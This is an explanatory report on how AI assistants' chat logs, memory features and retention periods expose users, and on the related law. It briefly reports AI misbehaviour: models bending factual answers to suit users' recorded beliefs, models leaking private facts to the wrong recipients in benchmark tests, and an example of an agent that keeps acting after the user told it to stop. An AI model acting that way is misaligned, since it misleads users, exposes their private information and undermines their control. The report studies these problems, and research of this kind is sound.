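# Should AI assistants remember less? Chat logs, memory and confidential inference as protection from the companies that run them

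## What an assistant keeps and who can reach it

An AI assistant, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or Meta AI, is a program that answers requests in ordinary language using a large language model, a system that has learned from vast amounts of text to produce more text. The model usually runs on a company's servers rather than the user's phone, so the company receives every question and in most cases keeps a copy. A log is a stored copy of prompts (what the user writes) and responses, with details such as the account, the time and the network address. Many assistants also have memory, which is information from past conversations that the assistant uses in later ones.

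These records can be very revealing. People sometimes tell an assistant more than they would type into a search engine, according to a discussion at the Global Network Initiative, a membership organisation that works on technology, privacy and free expression, reported in *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* (Abdalla, 2026). The records are also useful to companies, which search them for people who misuse the models and for signs that a model is behaving badly. Whether assistants should remember less therefore depends on what a company keeps and who can open it.

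In this report, a provider is a company that runs the model and its servers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta. A deployer is a business or public body, such as a hospital with an in-house chatbot, that offers a provider's model to its own staff or customers. The operator is whoever runs the assistant a person is using, whether provider, deployer or both. Some providers' documents use "operator" for deployers only.

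### One message and its records

Suppose a nurse tells ChatGPT that she has been drinking before shifts and asks how to stop without the hospital finding out.

Besides her words, OpenAI receives the IP address (the number that identifies an internet connection), the date and time, and the device's name and identifiers, according to its *US privacy policy*. It also works out a general location from the IP address. This is metadata, data about a message as opposed to its content. If she writes from the hospital's network, the metadata can suggest where she works even if she never says so. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* has a longer list, which on a phone includes call and message logs, contacts, installed apps and the content of the screen, depending on permissions.

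On the server, her message joins the working context, which is the text the model processes while it composes an answer. This consists of the conversation so far, plus any standing instructions and memories that the operator's software adds. A language model carries nothing over between requests on its own, so the software has to supply all of this text each time. To avoid processing the same text twice, providers cache some of the results. According to OpenAI's data guide for its API (the interface that connects businesses' software to its models), encrypted numbers computed from the text may stay on the machine that handled the request for up to 24 hours.

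After the assistant answers, the app saves the exchange in her chat history, its list of past conversations. This is the record she can see and delete from. When she deletes a chat, it disappears from her screen at once, and OpenAI schedules it for permanent deletion within 30 days, with exceptions for security and legal obligations, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*. Deleting the chat does not delete a file she had saved separately.

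If memory is on, the assistant may also have saved a note that she works nights and is trying to stop drinking, and may use it weeks later when she asks about sleep. Saved memories have their own delete control. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2026) introduced safety summaries, which she might not expect. They are short factual notes on earlier conversations that bear on suicide, self-harm or harm to others. A specially trained model writes them, and OpenAI keeps them for a limited time, apart from ordinary memory. Turning memory off does not turn off safety summaries.

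Classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, also check the exchange for misuse. On the API, OpenAI by default stores prompts, responses and the classifiers' output in an abuse-monitoring log. If a classifier flags a conversation, a person may read the stored text. Anthropic keeps flagged text for up to two years and the classifier's score for up to seven, according to its *How long do you store my data?* For the last five of those years, the company could still have a score that marks someone as suspicious but no longer have the text needed to check it.

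Training creates additional copies of chats. If a user of Claude allows it, Anthropic may keep de-identified chats in its training pipelines for years. Deleting a chat keeps it out of future training but does not remove it from models Anthropic has already trained. Google keeps chats that human reviewers have read, disconnected from the user's account, even after the user deletes them. OpenAI tells ChatGPT users that opting out of training does not delete or hide their saved chats. ConductAtlas, a site that tracks companies' terms, quotes a clause in Anthropic's privacy policy that lets the company use conversations flagged for safety review to improve its models even if the user has opted out of training.

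Finally, backups of some business files can remain for another 30 days after the files are deleted. OpenAI also keeps an audit record of erasure requests so that it can prove it complied. Each of these records has its own retention period, the time a company keeps it before deleting it, so a chat deleted from one can remain in several others.

### Who can reach the records, and what they could do

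The provider has the widest access to the nurse's chat. It can train on it, have staff read it, or use it to choose advertisements. OpenAI began testing ads in the United States in February 2026, on its Free and Go plans. With personalisation on, past chats and memory can help select the ad, though advertisers receive only aggregate figures, according to OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT*. The company does not place ads near conversations about personal health, so none should appear near her question about drinking. Meta (2025) announced that from December 16, 2025, it would use conversations with Meta AI to personalise content and ads in most regions, excluding sensitive topics such as trade union membership. Google does not use Gemini chats to show ads. Both OpenAI and Google say that they do not sell personal data, but OpenAI's policy allows user data to pass to a successor company with its other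 assets in a merger or bankruptcy.

An employer that deploys the assistant can discipline the nurse over what she wrote. Administrators of a ChatGPT business account may access the content of their staff's accounts. If she had registered a personal account with her work email address, OpenAI might tell the hospital that the account exists.

The state can obtain chat records and use them to prosecute people. Compelled disclosure means that a company hands over records because a court, police force or government legally requires it. A preservation order is a court order to keep records that the company would otherwise delete. The known numbers are small but rising. TechSpot's *Your ChatGPT conversations could end up in court, and they're not protected* reports that OpenAI disclosed data from more than 80 accounts in the second half of 2025, over four times as many as a year earlier. It also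 cites a Washington Post count of 12 public court cases involving chatbot conversations in two years. Neither figure covers every case, because much evidence never becomes public and the police often find chats on a suspect's own phone without asking the company. The other side in a civil lawsuit can also obtain chats.

Outsiders with no right to the records may also reach them, and could blackmail the nurse by threatening to send her message to the hospital. In October 2026 researchers at Cybernews found an open storage bucket belonging to 302.ai, which resells access to many AI models. It held 17.6 million files, including private chats and business documents, as Abdullahi (2026) reported in *302.ai Data Leak Exposes Private Chats and 17.6M Files*. More than 144,000 chat logs contained personal information, though Tech Times UK's *AI Data Leak Exposes 22.7TB of Files, Including Private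 Chats* (2026) adds that nobody had confirmed malicious access. An attacker may not need to break into a company at all. Antipov (2026), in *ChatGPT стал корпоративной утечкой*, reported that password-stealing malware had collected AI account logins from about 80,000 organisations. A stolen login gives an intruder the same access to the chat history as the owner, and changing the password may not end a session the intruder already has open.

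### Three meanings of "remember less"

People who want assistants to remember less may want the assistant to recall less, the company to store less, or the company to be able to read less. A user can get any one of these without the other two.

OpenAI can store a ChatGPT temporary chat even though the assistant can't recall it later. In its unpersonalised form, the chat uses no memories, creates none and stays out of the user's history. Yet OpenAI may keep a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes, according to its *Temporary chat in ChatGPT*, and an eligible enterprise customer can retrieve the chat during that time through a compliance tool. The nurse would see no record of the chat in her history, but OpenAI and her employer could both still get the transcript. The personalised form also leaves nothing in her history, but the assistant draws on everything it had already saved about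 her.

Under zero data retention (ZDR), an arrangement mostly for business customers, the provider stores no prompts or responses after processing a request, with stated exceptions. OpenAI, for example, still keeps images that a classifier flags as possible child sexual abuse material, because the law requires it to report them. An assistant can still draw on past conversations under ZDR if the customer stores them. A hospital could run its chatbot under ZDR with OpenAI, keep every conversation on its own servers and send the relevant ones back to the model with each new question. A nurse who uses the chatbot would then have some protection from OpenAI but none from the hospital. The hospital might even monitor her more closely, since OpenAI makes ZDR customers responsible for ensuring that their users follow its policies.

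ZDR does not stop anyone from reading the text as it passes through the provider's machines, either, and customers normally have to trust the provider not to keep any of it. The security firm Dragos tested how reliable such promises are. Between July and November 2026, its researcher HD Moore and colleagues sent AI services about two million prompts, each containing a unique fake secret such as a password or an access key. Each secret was sent once, to one provider, so any attempt to use it identified the source of the leak, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Researcher Planted 2 Million Fake Secrets in AI Prompts*. Attackers used secrets sent to three providers, including some from requests flagged for ZDR, according to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*.

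A company can also store a great deal of data that it cannot read. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes storage under customer-managed keys, where the customer holds the encryption key and OpenAI's staff have no copy. Automated systems still process the content, but staff receive only a safety signal, a short label giving the type and severity of suspected misuse without the text that caused it. OpenAI's API guide also describes a weaker arrangement, in which the company keeps encrypted logs on its own infrastructure and excludes them from human review unless the law requires such review. That exception implies that somebody can still open the logs, so the protection depends on OpenAI following a rule, not on its lacking the key. Confidential inference goes further than either arrangement because the company operating the servers cannot read prompts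 or responses even while the servers are processing them. It typically relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE), a part of a processor whose memory is encrypted and closed to the machine's owner, and on attestation, a statement signed by the hardware that lets the user's device check which software is running.

### Why this is an alignment question

Alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to act on the goals and interests of the people it is supposed to serve. In practice, the records it can use help determine who those people are. An assistant with a note about the nurse's drinking could steer her towards treatment, keep her talking, or alert her manager. The same underlying model might do any of these, depending on which records reach it and who gives the instructions. OpenAI says that ads do not influence ChatGPT's answers and that it does not optimise for time spent. A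 critic of Meta's plan, quoted by Fortune (2025), thought that using chats for advertising probably adds to the financial incentive to keep people chatting. A company can change its policy later, and it has more to gain from doing so if it holds a large store of old conversations.

Records also help people find problems in how the model behaves. A user sees only her own conversations. If an assistant were advising nurses everywhere to hide a drinking problem, no single nurse could tell that it was a pattern, but a provider with logs could. Google has reviewers judge whether Gemini's responses were inaccurate or harmful, which they can do only because the responses were saved. Records are needed even more for agents, assistants that carry out long tasks on their own, because some risks develop over the course of a task. One example from OpenAI is a system that continues to act after the user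 has told it to stop.

The stored data that lets a provider check for misuse also exposes users. Someone can split a dangerous project into innocent-looking questions or spread it over several accounts. Cross-session detection looks for misuse in the pattern of many requests, sessions or accounts, so it needs some data to be kept from one request to the next. Users can benefit too: in OpenAI's internal tests, safety summaries improved safe responses across separate conversations by 39% in suicide and self-harm cases. But whatever is kept is also available to advertisers, employers, prosecutors and thieves, and a government can obtain only what a company has kept and can link to a person. In August 2026 two leading providers drew opposite conclusions. Anthropic required business customers who wanted its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to accept 30 days of retention, while OpenAI said it believed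 it could serve its most advanced models safely without keeping the data, as Axios reported in *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

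## How long logs are kept and what sets the period

Thirty days is the most common period in AI companies' retention rules, but companies start counting from different events, so users can rarely tell from that figure how long a conversation will be kept. ChatGPT's 30 days start when the user deletes a chat, so an undeleted chat stays in the account indefinitely. Anthropic's 30 days for API requests start when the company receives the text, and deletion is automatic.

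### From collection to backup

A retention period covers only what a company has collected, and an assistant that works on a user's files can collect far more than it needs. In one test, Grok Build, a coding tool from SpaceXAI, uploaded 5.1 gigabytes for a task that required 192 kilobytes, according to Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026). Elon Musk, the chief executive, then promised to delete everything users had uploaded until then. Users have to take such a promise on trust, which they wouldn't have to do if the files had never left their computers.

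How long a company keeps text depends on why it stores it. OpenAI's API keeps an abuse-monitoring log to catch misuse. Separately, it stores application state, the data that a feature needs in order to work, for periods that vary widely. According to OpenAI, a response that the model writes in the background stays on disk for roughly ten minutes, and audio output for an hour. The company's Responses interface stores each response for at least 30 days by default. Files and saved conversations stay until the customer deletes them, though the customer can also set an expiry date for files.

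Even with a ZDR agreement, a developer can therefore lengthen the retention period by choosing certain features. Anthropic's *API and data retention* lists the features that its ZDR arrangements don't cover. Batch processing, which handles many requests together, keeps data for 29 days. Code execution keeps it for up to 30 days, and uploaded files stay until the customer deletes them or they expire. ZDR customers can usually still use these features, but the data involved then falls outside the agreement. If a hospital with ZDR uploaded its shift reports as files, Anthropic would store them. Some products are outside ZDR altogether. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* points out that ZDR never applied to the consumer versions of ChatGPT, and Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a minimum retention period of 30 days for its strongest models,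 with limited exceptions.

Classifiers scan stored text for misuse. On the Gemini API, according to Google's *Abuse monitoring*, Google keeps all prompts, added context and responses for 55 days. Automated systems check them for prohibited content such as hate speech. If a customer's project repeatedly looks suspicious, authorised staff may read the flagged text and confirm or correct the classifier's decision.

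Flagged chats are usually kept longer. Anthropic's limits of two years for flagged text and seven for safety scores apply to business customers as well as consumers, according to its *How long do you store my organization’s data?* A ZDR agreement does not remove these limits. Anthropic may still keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years, and it retains the classifier's results in any case. An automated flag is enough to trigger the longer period, so a mistaken flag can have the same effect as a correct one. For example, a nurse who asks what dose of a sedative is dangerous may be checking a prescription, but a classifier could wrongly flag the question as harmful.

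OpenAI sets no fixed maximum period for keeping text it needs for security. On the API, it may keep logs beyond 30 days where this is "reasonably necessary to protect our services or any third party from harm". It also reserves the right to withdraw zero data retention from a customer for a specific model, with advance written notice, to investigate or prevent severe risks. OpenAI could then keep that customer's flagged conversations and have staff read them.

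Some misuse checks can work without a store of old text. Microsoft has said that abuse monitoring in Microsoft 365 Copilot, its assistant for office software, happens in real time and doesn't give the company standing access to customers' data. A real-time check can stop a bad request as it arrives, but it is much less suited to detecting misuse spread across sessions.

OpenAI and Anthropic both allow 30 days for deletion. Archiving a ChatGPT chat hides it but does not start the 30 days. Submitting feedback can keep chats stored for years longer. When a Gemini user has turned off the setting that saves activity, Google normally keeps chats for 72 hours. If that user submits feedback on an answer, Google also collects up to the last 24 hours of chats and may keep the reviewed material for three years. Anthropic keeps data associated with feedback for five years.

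Backups can also lengthen the period. Companies copy their data so they can recover from a failure, and letting a whole backup expire is usually easier than removing one conversation from it. That probably explains why OpenAI keeps some backups for an extra 30 days. Google gives possible system failure as one reason for its 72-hour period.

An employer may also have copies that last much longer than the provider's. OpenAI's compliance platform, which lets large customers inspect their staff's use of ChatGPT, holds logs for 30 days, but OpenAI advises customers who want a longer record to download the logs continuously. Anthropic itself keeps a feed of account activity for six years and, by default, keeps transcripts of sessions that employees run on their own machines, in apps such as Claude Code, for the same period. Anthropic says an organisation can set a different period for the transcripts.

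### The periods in late 2026

The table gives the periods that the main providers publish for their consumer and business services. Microsoft's figures are for the consumer version of its Copilot assistant, not the one in its office software.

| Company | Service | Ordinary conversations | Temporary chats | Flagged or reviewed text | Training and feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | ChatGPT (consumer) | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Longer if security or the law requires; no fixed limit | No fixed limit for chats already de-identified |
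| Anthropic | Claude Free, Pro and Max | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | No separate period | Text up to 2 years; safety scores up to 7 years | Up to 5 years if the user allows training; feedback 5 years |
| Google | Gemini Apps | 18 months by default; the user can choose 3 months, 36 months or no limit | 72 hours | Up to 3 years if a person has reviewed the chat | Reviewed feedback up to 3 years |
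| Microsoft | Copilot (consumer) | 18 months by default, or until the user deletes them | No separate period | No separate period | Training unless the user opts out; no separate period |
| OpenAI | API | Abuse logs up to 30 days; other data depends on the feature | None | Longer if the law or protection from harm requires | No training unless the customer opts in |
| Anthropic | Claude API | Up to 30 days | None | Text up to 2 years; safety scores up to 7 years | Feedback 5 years |
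| Anthropic | Claude business plans | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | Up to 30 days | Text up to 2 years; safety scores up to 7 years | Feedback 5 years |
| Google | Gemini API | 55 days (as of February 2026) | None | No separate period | No training on abuse logs |

Two other consumer services have private modes. Grok's terms allow up to 30 days to delete private chats and anything else a user asks to have removed, according to a clause quoted in ConductAtlas' *Provision record*. Meta's Incognito Chat, available in WhatsApp and the Meta AI app, does not save conversations, according to Meta's *Introducing a Completely Private Way to Chat With AI* (2026).

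Which service keeps the least depends on what the user does. With the default settings, ChatGPT and Claude keep chats until the user deletes them, while Gemini and Copilot delete them after 18 months. If the user deletes every chat immediately, most ChatGPT and Claude conversations should disappear within a month. Gemini keeps any chat that a reviewer has already read, even if the user deletes it.

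Thirty days also doesn't seem to be a technical minimum. OpenAI may keep temporary chats ten times as long as Google does, though both companies cite safety. Yet Google keeps developers' prompts for 55 days to look for violations of its policies. Developers can send requests in bulk, which may justify a longer period, but these policies don't explain why Google chose 55 days rather than 20 or 90. Retention periods also change over time. In 2024, Anthropic's stated deletion period was 90 days for prompts and outputs, and ten years for feedback. Large customers can sometimes choose the period themselves. OpenAI lets qualifying organisations configure how long it retains their data, according to its *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*.

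### What the law requires

The main legal pressure to keep less comes from the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), in force since 2018. Its principle of data minimisation limits personal data to what is necessary for a stated purpose. Its principle of storage limitation lets a company keep data in a form that identifies people only for as long as that purpose requires. Neither principle sets a number of days. The company picks a period, must tell people what it is or how it will decide, and must be able to justify it to a regulator.

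How long a company can keep chats therefore depends largely on the purposes it names. Google relies on its contract with the user to answer questions, and on consent for some features, including memory. To improve its models and detect abuse, it relies on "legitimate interests", a legal ground that lets a company process data without consent if its reasons outweigh the effect on the person. The need to answer a question ends quickly, but abuse detection can justify keeping text for longer, and model improvement can go on for years. A company with several purposes can defend several retention periods for the same chat.

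The GDPR also gives people a right to erasure. A company must delete personal data on request if, for example, it no longer needs the data or the person has withdrawn the consent it relied on. Exceptions include data that the company needs to meet a legal obligation or deal with a legal claim. The regulation doesn't cover anonymous data, but removing a name or an account number may not be enough to make a chat anonymous. If the nurse mentions her ward, her shifts and a recent incident, a colleague could recognise her.

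The EU's AI Act, by contrast, sets a minimum period for keeping some systems' logs. It requires high-risk AI systems to record events automatically, so that people can trace what happened when something goes wrong. The system's supplier and the organisation using it must each keep the logs under their control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law, particularly data protection law, provides otherwise. The high-risk category includes AI for screening job applicants, judging creditworthiness and deciding which emergency patients to treat first. It does not normally include a general chatbot that helps with letters and recipes.

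The Act originally applied these duties from August 2, 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. Whether an organisation must already keep logs depends on that amendment.

The two laws conflict less than they seem to. The AI Act requires records of events that help to identify risks and monitor the system, not necessarily full transcripts. A hospital that used a model to rank emergency patients could log the time, the software version, the ranking and any decision by staff to override it. Since the duty covers only logs under an organisation's control, the hospital could keep these logs itself and use ZDR, so that the provider kept no transcripts except any that fell under ZDR's exceptions.

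HIPAA, the main US health privacy law, doesn't require quick deletion either. Anthropic tells organisations that handle patients' data under HIPAA that they don't also need ZDR. The company can keep the data if it encrypts the data, restricts access and records who opened it.

Even under zero data retention (ZDR), US federal law requires online providers that learn of apparent child sexual abuse material on their services to report it to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, a non-profit that passes reports to the police. Since 2024, providers have had to preserve the contents of a report for a year, up from 90 days. The law does not require them to search for such material, but OpenAI scans the images and files that customers submit and keeps any flagged image for a person to review.

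There is a strong reason for this exception, since the images can be evidence of a serious crime against a child. But it makes "zero" retention depend on a classifier's accuracy. If a children's hospital sent clinical photographs to the model, OpenAI could keep one that was wrongly flagged and show it to a reviewer. The exception covers only flagged images, so it does not justify storing everyone else's conversations.

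### What a shorter period buys

A simple model gives a rough idea of how much protection a shorter period provides. Suppose that somebody will eventually demand a certain conversation, perhaps a prosecutor or the other side in a lawsuit, and that the company deletes it after W days. Suppose also that the delay before the demand follows an exponential distribution with an average of 180 days. This means that if no demand has come yet, the chance of one arriving in the next day is always the same, about 0.6%. The chance that W days pass without a demand is e^(−W/180), where e is about 2.718. The chance that the demand arrives while the conversation still exists is therefore:

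P = 1 − e^(−W/180)

This comes to about 4% for a 7-day period, 15% for 30 days, 26% for the Gemini API's 55 days, 95% for 18 months and 98% for two years. Cutting a two-year period to 18 months would hardly help the user, while cutting it to 30 days would defeat most demands. The 180-day average is only an illustration. For a 30-day period, the figure would be 28% with an average of 90 days and 8% with an average of 360 days. Most conversations never attract a demand, so the chance of disclosure for an ordinary chat is far lower than any of these figures.

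The same calculation applies to people with good reasons to want the log. If a user discovers months later that an assistant gave her dangerous advice, or an investigator traces a crime back to a chat, there is an 85% chance that a company with a 30-day retention period has already deleted its copy.

W must be counted from the day of the conversation, but ChatGPT's 30 days start only when the user deletes the chat, so they protect less than they seem to. If the nurse deletes her chat immediately, W is at most 30 days, and the chance that a demand comes while the company still has the chat is about 15%. If she waits three months, W is about 120 days and the chance is 49%. If she never deletes it, the company will still have it whenever the demand comes.

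If Anthropic's systems flag a conversation, the retention period can rise from 30 days to two years, and the chance from 15% to 98%. Investigators are probably more interested in flagged conversations, so an average across all chats would understate the risk for the people most likely to face a demand.

A legal hold, an instruction to keep records because of a legal dispute, stops their deletion. When a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chats in 2025, the company could no longer delete the chats of users covered by the order on its usual 30-day schedule.

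In a data breach, a thief may copy every stored chat at once, and deleting the originals afterwards doesn't remove the thief's copies. The size of the loss therefore depends on how many chats the company is storing that day. If usage is steady, keeping chats for two years exposes about 24 times as many as keeping them for 30 days. Cutting the period from 30 days to seven reduces the number exposed by about three quarters.

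Real demands may also come much sooner than in the model. Police who arrest someone may ask for that day's chats within hours, before any ordinary retention period would have deleted them. If a fifth of demands arrived on the same day and the rest followed the model, the chance of disclosure would be 23% with a 7-day period and 32% with a 30-day period. A user who fears a same-day demand needs a company that never stores the text or cannot read it.

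## Memory that carries over between conversations

Deleting a chat, even quickly, doesn't always delete what the assistant saved from it. Suppose the nurse asks her question about drinking and deletes the chat the same evening. If ChatGPT has saved a note that she is trying to stop drinking, the note can remain, and ChatGPT can use it months later when she asks for help with a letter to her landlord.

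### How assistants remember

Software gives the model memory by adding text to the prompt. The text can come from a list of saved facts, a search of old chats, or a profile that the model writes about the user. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini each combine at least two of these.

ChatGPT's memory began with saved facts in April 2024. During a conversation the model writes down short statements, such as "works nights", mostly when the user asks it to remember something. Gemini users can also ask it to remember facts, or type them into a settings page, according to Google's *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*. *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that assistants usually add the same set of memories at the start of every conversation, judging by hidden instructions that people have extracted from them. The model would therefore receive the nurse's note even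 when she asked for a recipe, but she can read the whole list and delete any entry.

With search, old chats enter the prompt only when the model looks for them. The software developer Simon Willison examined an early version of Claude's memory and found two search tools, one for finding chats on a topic and one for fetching recent chats, but no stored profile. Claude still offers this search on paid plans, alongside a newer kind of memory. Each search appears in the conversation, with links to the chats Claude used, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*.

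A profile is harder for the user to inspect. OpenAI found that saved facts went stale and missed whatever the model hadn't written down at the time. In April 2025 it added a background process that reads many chats and writes a profile of the user, and in June 2026 it released a more capable version, described in OpenAI's *Dreaming*. The process revises the profile over time, so a note that the user is going to Singapore in July later says that she went there in July 2026. Depending on her plan and region, ChatGPT can also draw on her files and connected apps such as Gmail. She can read and correct a summary of the profile, but the summary omits some of what ChatGPT can use. The list of sources under a personalised answer may also be incomplete, according to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*.

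Claude now writes separate notes on individual topics during a chat and lists them all in its settings. Google collects Gemini chats, along with summaries of them and what it calls "personalised insights".

### What deleting a chat leaves behind

Whether the nurse's note outlives her chat depends on the kind of memory that holds it.

| Memory | If she deletes the chat | What else she has to do |
|---|---|---|
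| ChatGPT saved memories | The note can stay | Delete the note; OpenAI may keep a log of it for up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT profile | The summary may still mention her drinking | Delete it from the summary and from any other chats, files or apps that mention it |
| Claude chat search | Claude can no longer find the chat | Nothing |
| Claude topic notes | The note stays | Delete the note in the settings |
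| Claude daily summary (older version, for Enterprise plans) | The information drops out within 24 hours | Nothing |

Deleting a chat removes less under Anthropic's newer memory design. The older summary depended on the chats, so deleting one also removed what the summary had taken from it. The newer topic notes remain even when a chat expires under an employer's retention rules, so limiting how long chats are kept no longer limits how long facts from them are kept. Anthropic could presumably link each note to its source again, but it would then need a rule for notes that draw on several chats.

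Some controls that sound like deletion leave the stored information in place. ChatGPT's "Don't mention this again" makes the assistant less likely to raise a subject but doesn't delete the source. Turning memory off keeps the old chats, and ChatGPT may learn from them again if the user turns it back on. A separate switch stops ChatGPT from referring to past chats and schedules the information it drew from them for deletion within 30 days. In Claude, pausing memory keeps the existing notes, while resetting it deletes them permanently.

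An employer may also obtain the notes. Anthropic says the owners of a business account can't view or edit an employee's individual memories, but the organisation's data exports include them. Both companies limit hospitals' use of memory. OpenAI turns the new memory off by default in ChatGPT for Healthcare and tells customers not to enter patients' information when using the feature, because its HIPAA contract doesn't cover it. Anthropic doesn't offer memory to organisations with HIPAA agreements.

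### Agents that are always on

An agent that works for days needs a record of what it has done and what it is waiting for, while a chatbot can answer questions without memory. In September 2026 OpenAI introduced dots, personal agents that keep working after the user closes the chat. *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that each dot has its own computer and browser in the cloud, can connect to more than 4,000 apps, and carries context between ChatGPT, Slack and Microsoft Teams. Dots ask for approval before sensitive actions.

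If the nurse asked such an agent to find her a treatment programme, it would need her insurance details and a record of which clinics it had contacted and which had not yet replied. It might also need to stay logged in to her email. The data Google collects for Gemini includes screen captures from a remote browser and cookies that contain login information for websites. A thief who stole the nurse's profile would learn about her drinking, and with a working login cookie could also write to the clinics in her name.

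Privacy International worries in *Do early steps into agentic AI respect our needs for privacy* that agents will create new datasets about people and store them in the cloud, beyond those people's reach. But much of what an agent needs could be temporary. Once the nurse has a place in a programme, the software could delete the list of clinics and the login, and the task would no longer require a note about her drinking.

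Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office tasks, can use what Claude remembers from chats, and Claude can use information from Cowork tasks in chats. This happens only when Cowork runs in the cloud, since sessions on the user's own computer don't use memory.

### A year of chats on one page

Someone who writes 300 words a day to an assistant produces about 110,000 words a year, roughly the length of a novel. Most of it will be dull, and an investigator or a thief would have to find the few lines that matter. A profile puts those details in a few hundred words. Profiles also make people easier to compare. A company that wanted to sell something to everyone trying to stop drinking could search short profiles far more easily than raw chats.

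A profile can contain things the user never said. At a privacy hackathon in Dublin, whose proposals OpenAI (2026) published without endorsing them, one team pointed out that inferred information can be more sensitive than the raw data. If the nurse asks about night shifts, hangovers and sick pay in three separate chats, a model could infer that she drinks. The inference could be wrong, because she might have been asking for a colleague. Once she deletes the chats, nobody who reads the profile can check the inference against them.

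The profile also lasts longer. If the nurse deletes a chat immediately, it will probably be gone before anybody demands it. A saved note has no end date, so it will still be there unless she finds and deletes it.

### How often memory leaks

Memory can also lead the assistant itself to reveal facts to the wrong person. Researchers usually study this using Helen Nissenbaum's 2004 idea of contextual integrity, which holds that information should flow only in ways that fit the setting in which people shared it. The nurse may want her doctor, but not her landlord, to know about her drinking.

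Mireshghallah, Mangaokar and colleagues at Meta turned this idea into a test in *CIMemories* (2025). They generated ten fictional people, each with about 147 facts covering health, money, housing, legal trouble and other areas. Each person also had about 46 tasks that involved writing to somebody, such as applying for a loan or negotiating a lease.

The researchers had GPT-5 judge whether each fact belonged in each message from the viewpoints of three kinds of people, ranging from very protective of their privacy to unconcerned about it. They kept only the judgments on which all three agreed. The average task had about seven facts that the message needed and 84 that it should leave out. Each model then received all of a person's facts and wrote every message five times, and another model checked which facts appeared in full.

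GPT-4o revealed the smallest share of facts at least once in the wrong setting, at 15%, and Qwen-3 32B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, revealed the largest, at 69%. The share was 25% for GPT-5 and 44% for Claude Sonnet 4. One message, meant to negotiate a lease, disclosed to the landlord that a state board had suspended the tenant's nursing licence. Another, sent to a company's benefits office, included a divorce case number.

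These figures are worst cases. A fact counts as leaked if it slips out in any one of the tasks and attempts, so 69% is not the share of facts that leak in a typical message. If a fact has probability p of appearing in a message where it doesn't belong, and each message is independent, the chance that it appears at least once in n messages is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If p is 0.1%, P is about 10% after 100 messages, so even a careful assistant can reveal a lot over years of use. GPT-5 leaked 0.1% of facts after one task, 9.6% after 40 tasks, and 25.1% when the researchers ran each of the 40 tasks five times. For a person with 147 facts in memory, that is about 14 facts after 40 tasks and 37 after the repeated runs.

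The models often identified which part of someone's life was relevant but not which details. In messages to a financial aid office, GPT-5 shared 82% of the financial facts the office needed and leaked 14% of those it didn't need. Instructions to protect privacy reduced the leaks but also led the models to omit more of the necessary facts. Reasoning, in which a model works through a problem before it answers, helped more. In a comparison of two versions of one model, the reasoning version leaked less and still included almost as many of the necessary facts.

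Real leakage could be higher or lower. The people were fictional, every model received all the facts at once, and the models are now more than a year old. But the checker counted only facts that a message stated in full, so it missed hints. *InferPriv* (2026) examines such hints, which let the recipient work out a private fact that the reply doesn't state. Further training can also make a model more likely to reveal private information. In an example from *Privacy Collapse* (2026), a model trained further to be helpful brings up an inheritance dispute in a visa application.

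Memory can also distort what the assistant tells the user herself. Pulipaka and colleagues gave 18 models questions together with an average of ten memories about the person asking. In 200 cases, they tested whether a memory from one part of the person's life intruded on an unrelated question. In another 200, they tested whether the model bent a factual answer to suit the user's recorded beliefs, a form of sycophancy. They ran each case three times and counted it as a failure if any answer was bad. The median model failed 53% of the intrusion cases and almost 98% of the sycophancy cases. GPT-5.2 did best, failing 4% and 59% respectively.

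The researchers had searched for cases that made other models fail, so ordinary users should see far fewer failures. But the memories did cause many of the intrusions. When the researchers replaced the memories with ones from other cases, the failure rate fell to between a half and a twelfth of its original level.

### Ways to limit memory

The simplest limit is to leave memory off until the user asks for it. Anthropic does this for business accounts on the new system but turns memory on by default for individuals. Without memory, users have to repeat themselves or accept vaguer answers. In an example from OpenAI, an underwater photographer asks what to buy for automatic flash control. ChatGPT gives a general checklist without memory, but with memory it names the part that fits the photographer's camera and lights.

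A filter could in theory pass on only the useful memories. Pulipaka and colleagues tried one that admits only memories similar in meaning to the question. At its strictest setting, intrusions fell from 50% to zero and sycophancy from 88% to 14%. But the models failed to make full use of a relevant memory in 97% of the cases where one would have helped, up from 20%. When a second model chose the memories, those failures rose less, from 19% to 27%, but intrusions fell only to 31% and sycophancy hardly changed. Better instructions to the model gave a more useful compromise. The most successful were to sort memories by relevance and never to treat the user's opinions as facts.

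By default, Claude also doesn't save notes on health, religion, politics and similar matters, and it never saves criminal history, immigration status or financial account numbers, even if the user asks. It should not save a note about the nurse's drinking unless she has turned on sensitive topics. Someone with a chronic illness has to opt in or explain it in each conversation, but most people lose little. Of the protections described here, this one probably reduces Claude's usefulness the least, although it depends on the model recognising sensitive facts.

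Expiry suits facts that stop being useful. Mireshghallah and colleagues found that adding facts irrelevant to the task steadily increased leaks and did not make the messages more complete, which is a good reason to let old facts expire. ChatGPT's background process updates old facts instead of deleting them, so the trip to Singapore stays in the profile as a past event. A six-month limit would remove the trip, but it could also remove a nut allergy the user mentioned only once. An assistant could delete plans after a short time and let the user mark a few facts as permanent.

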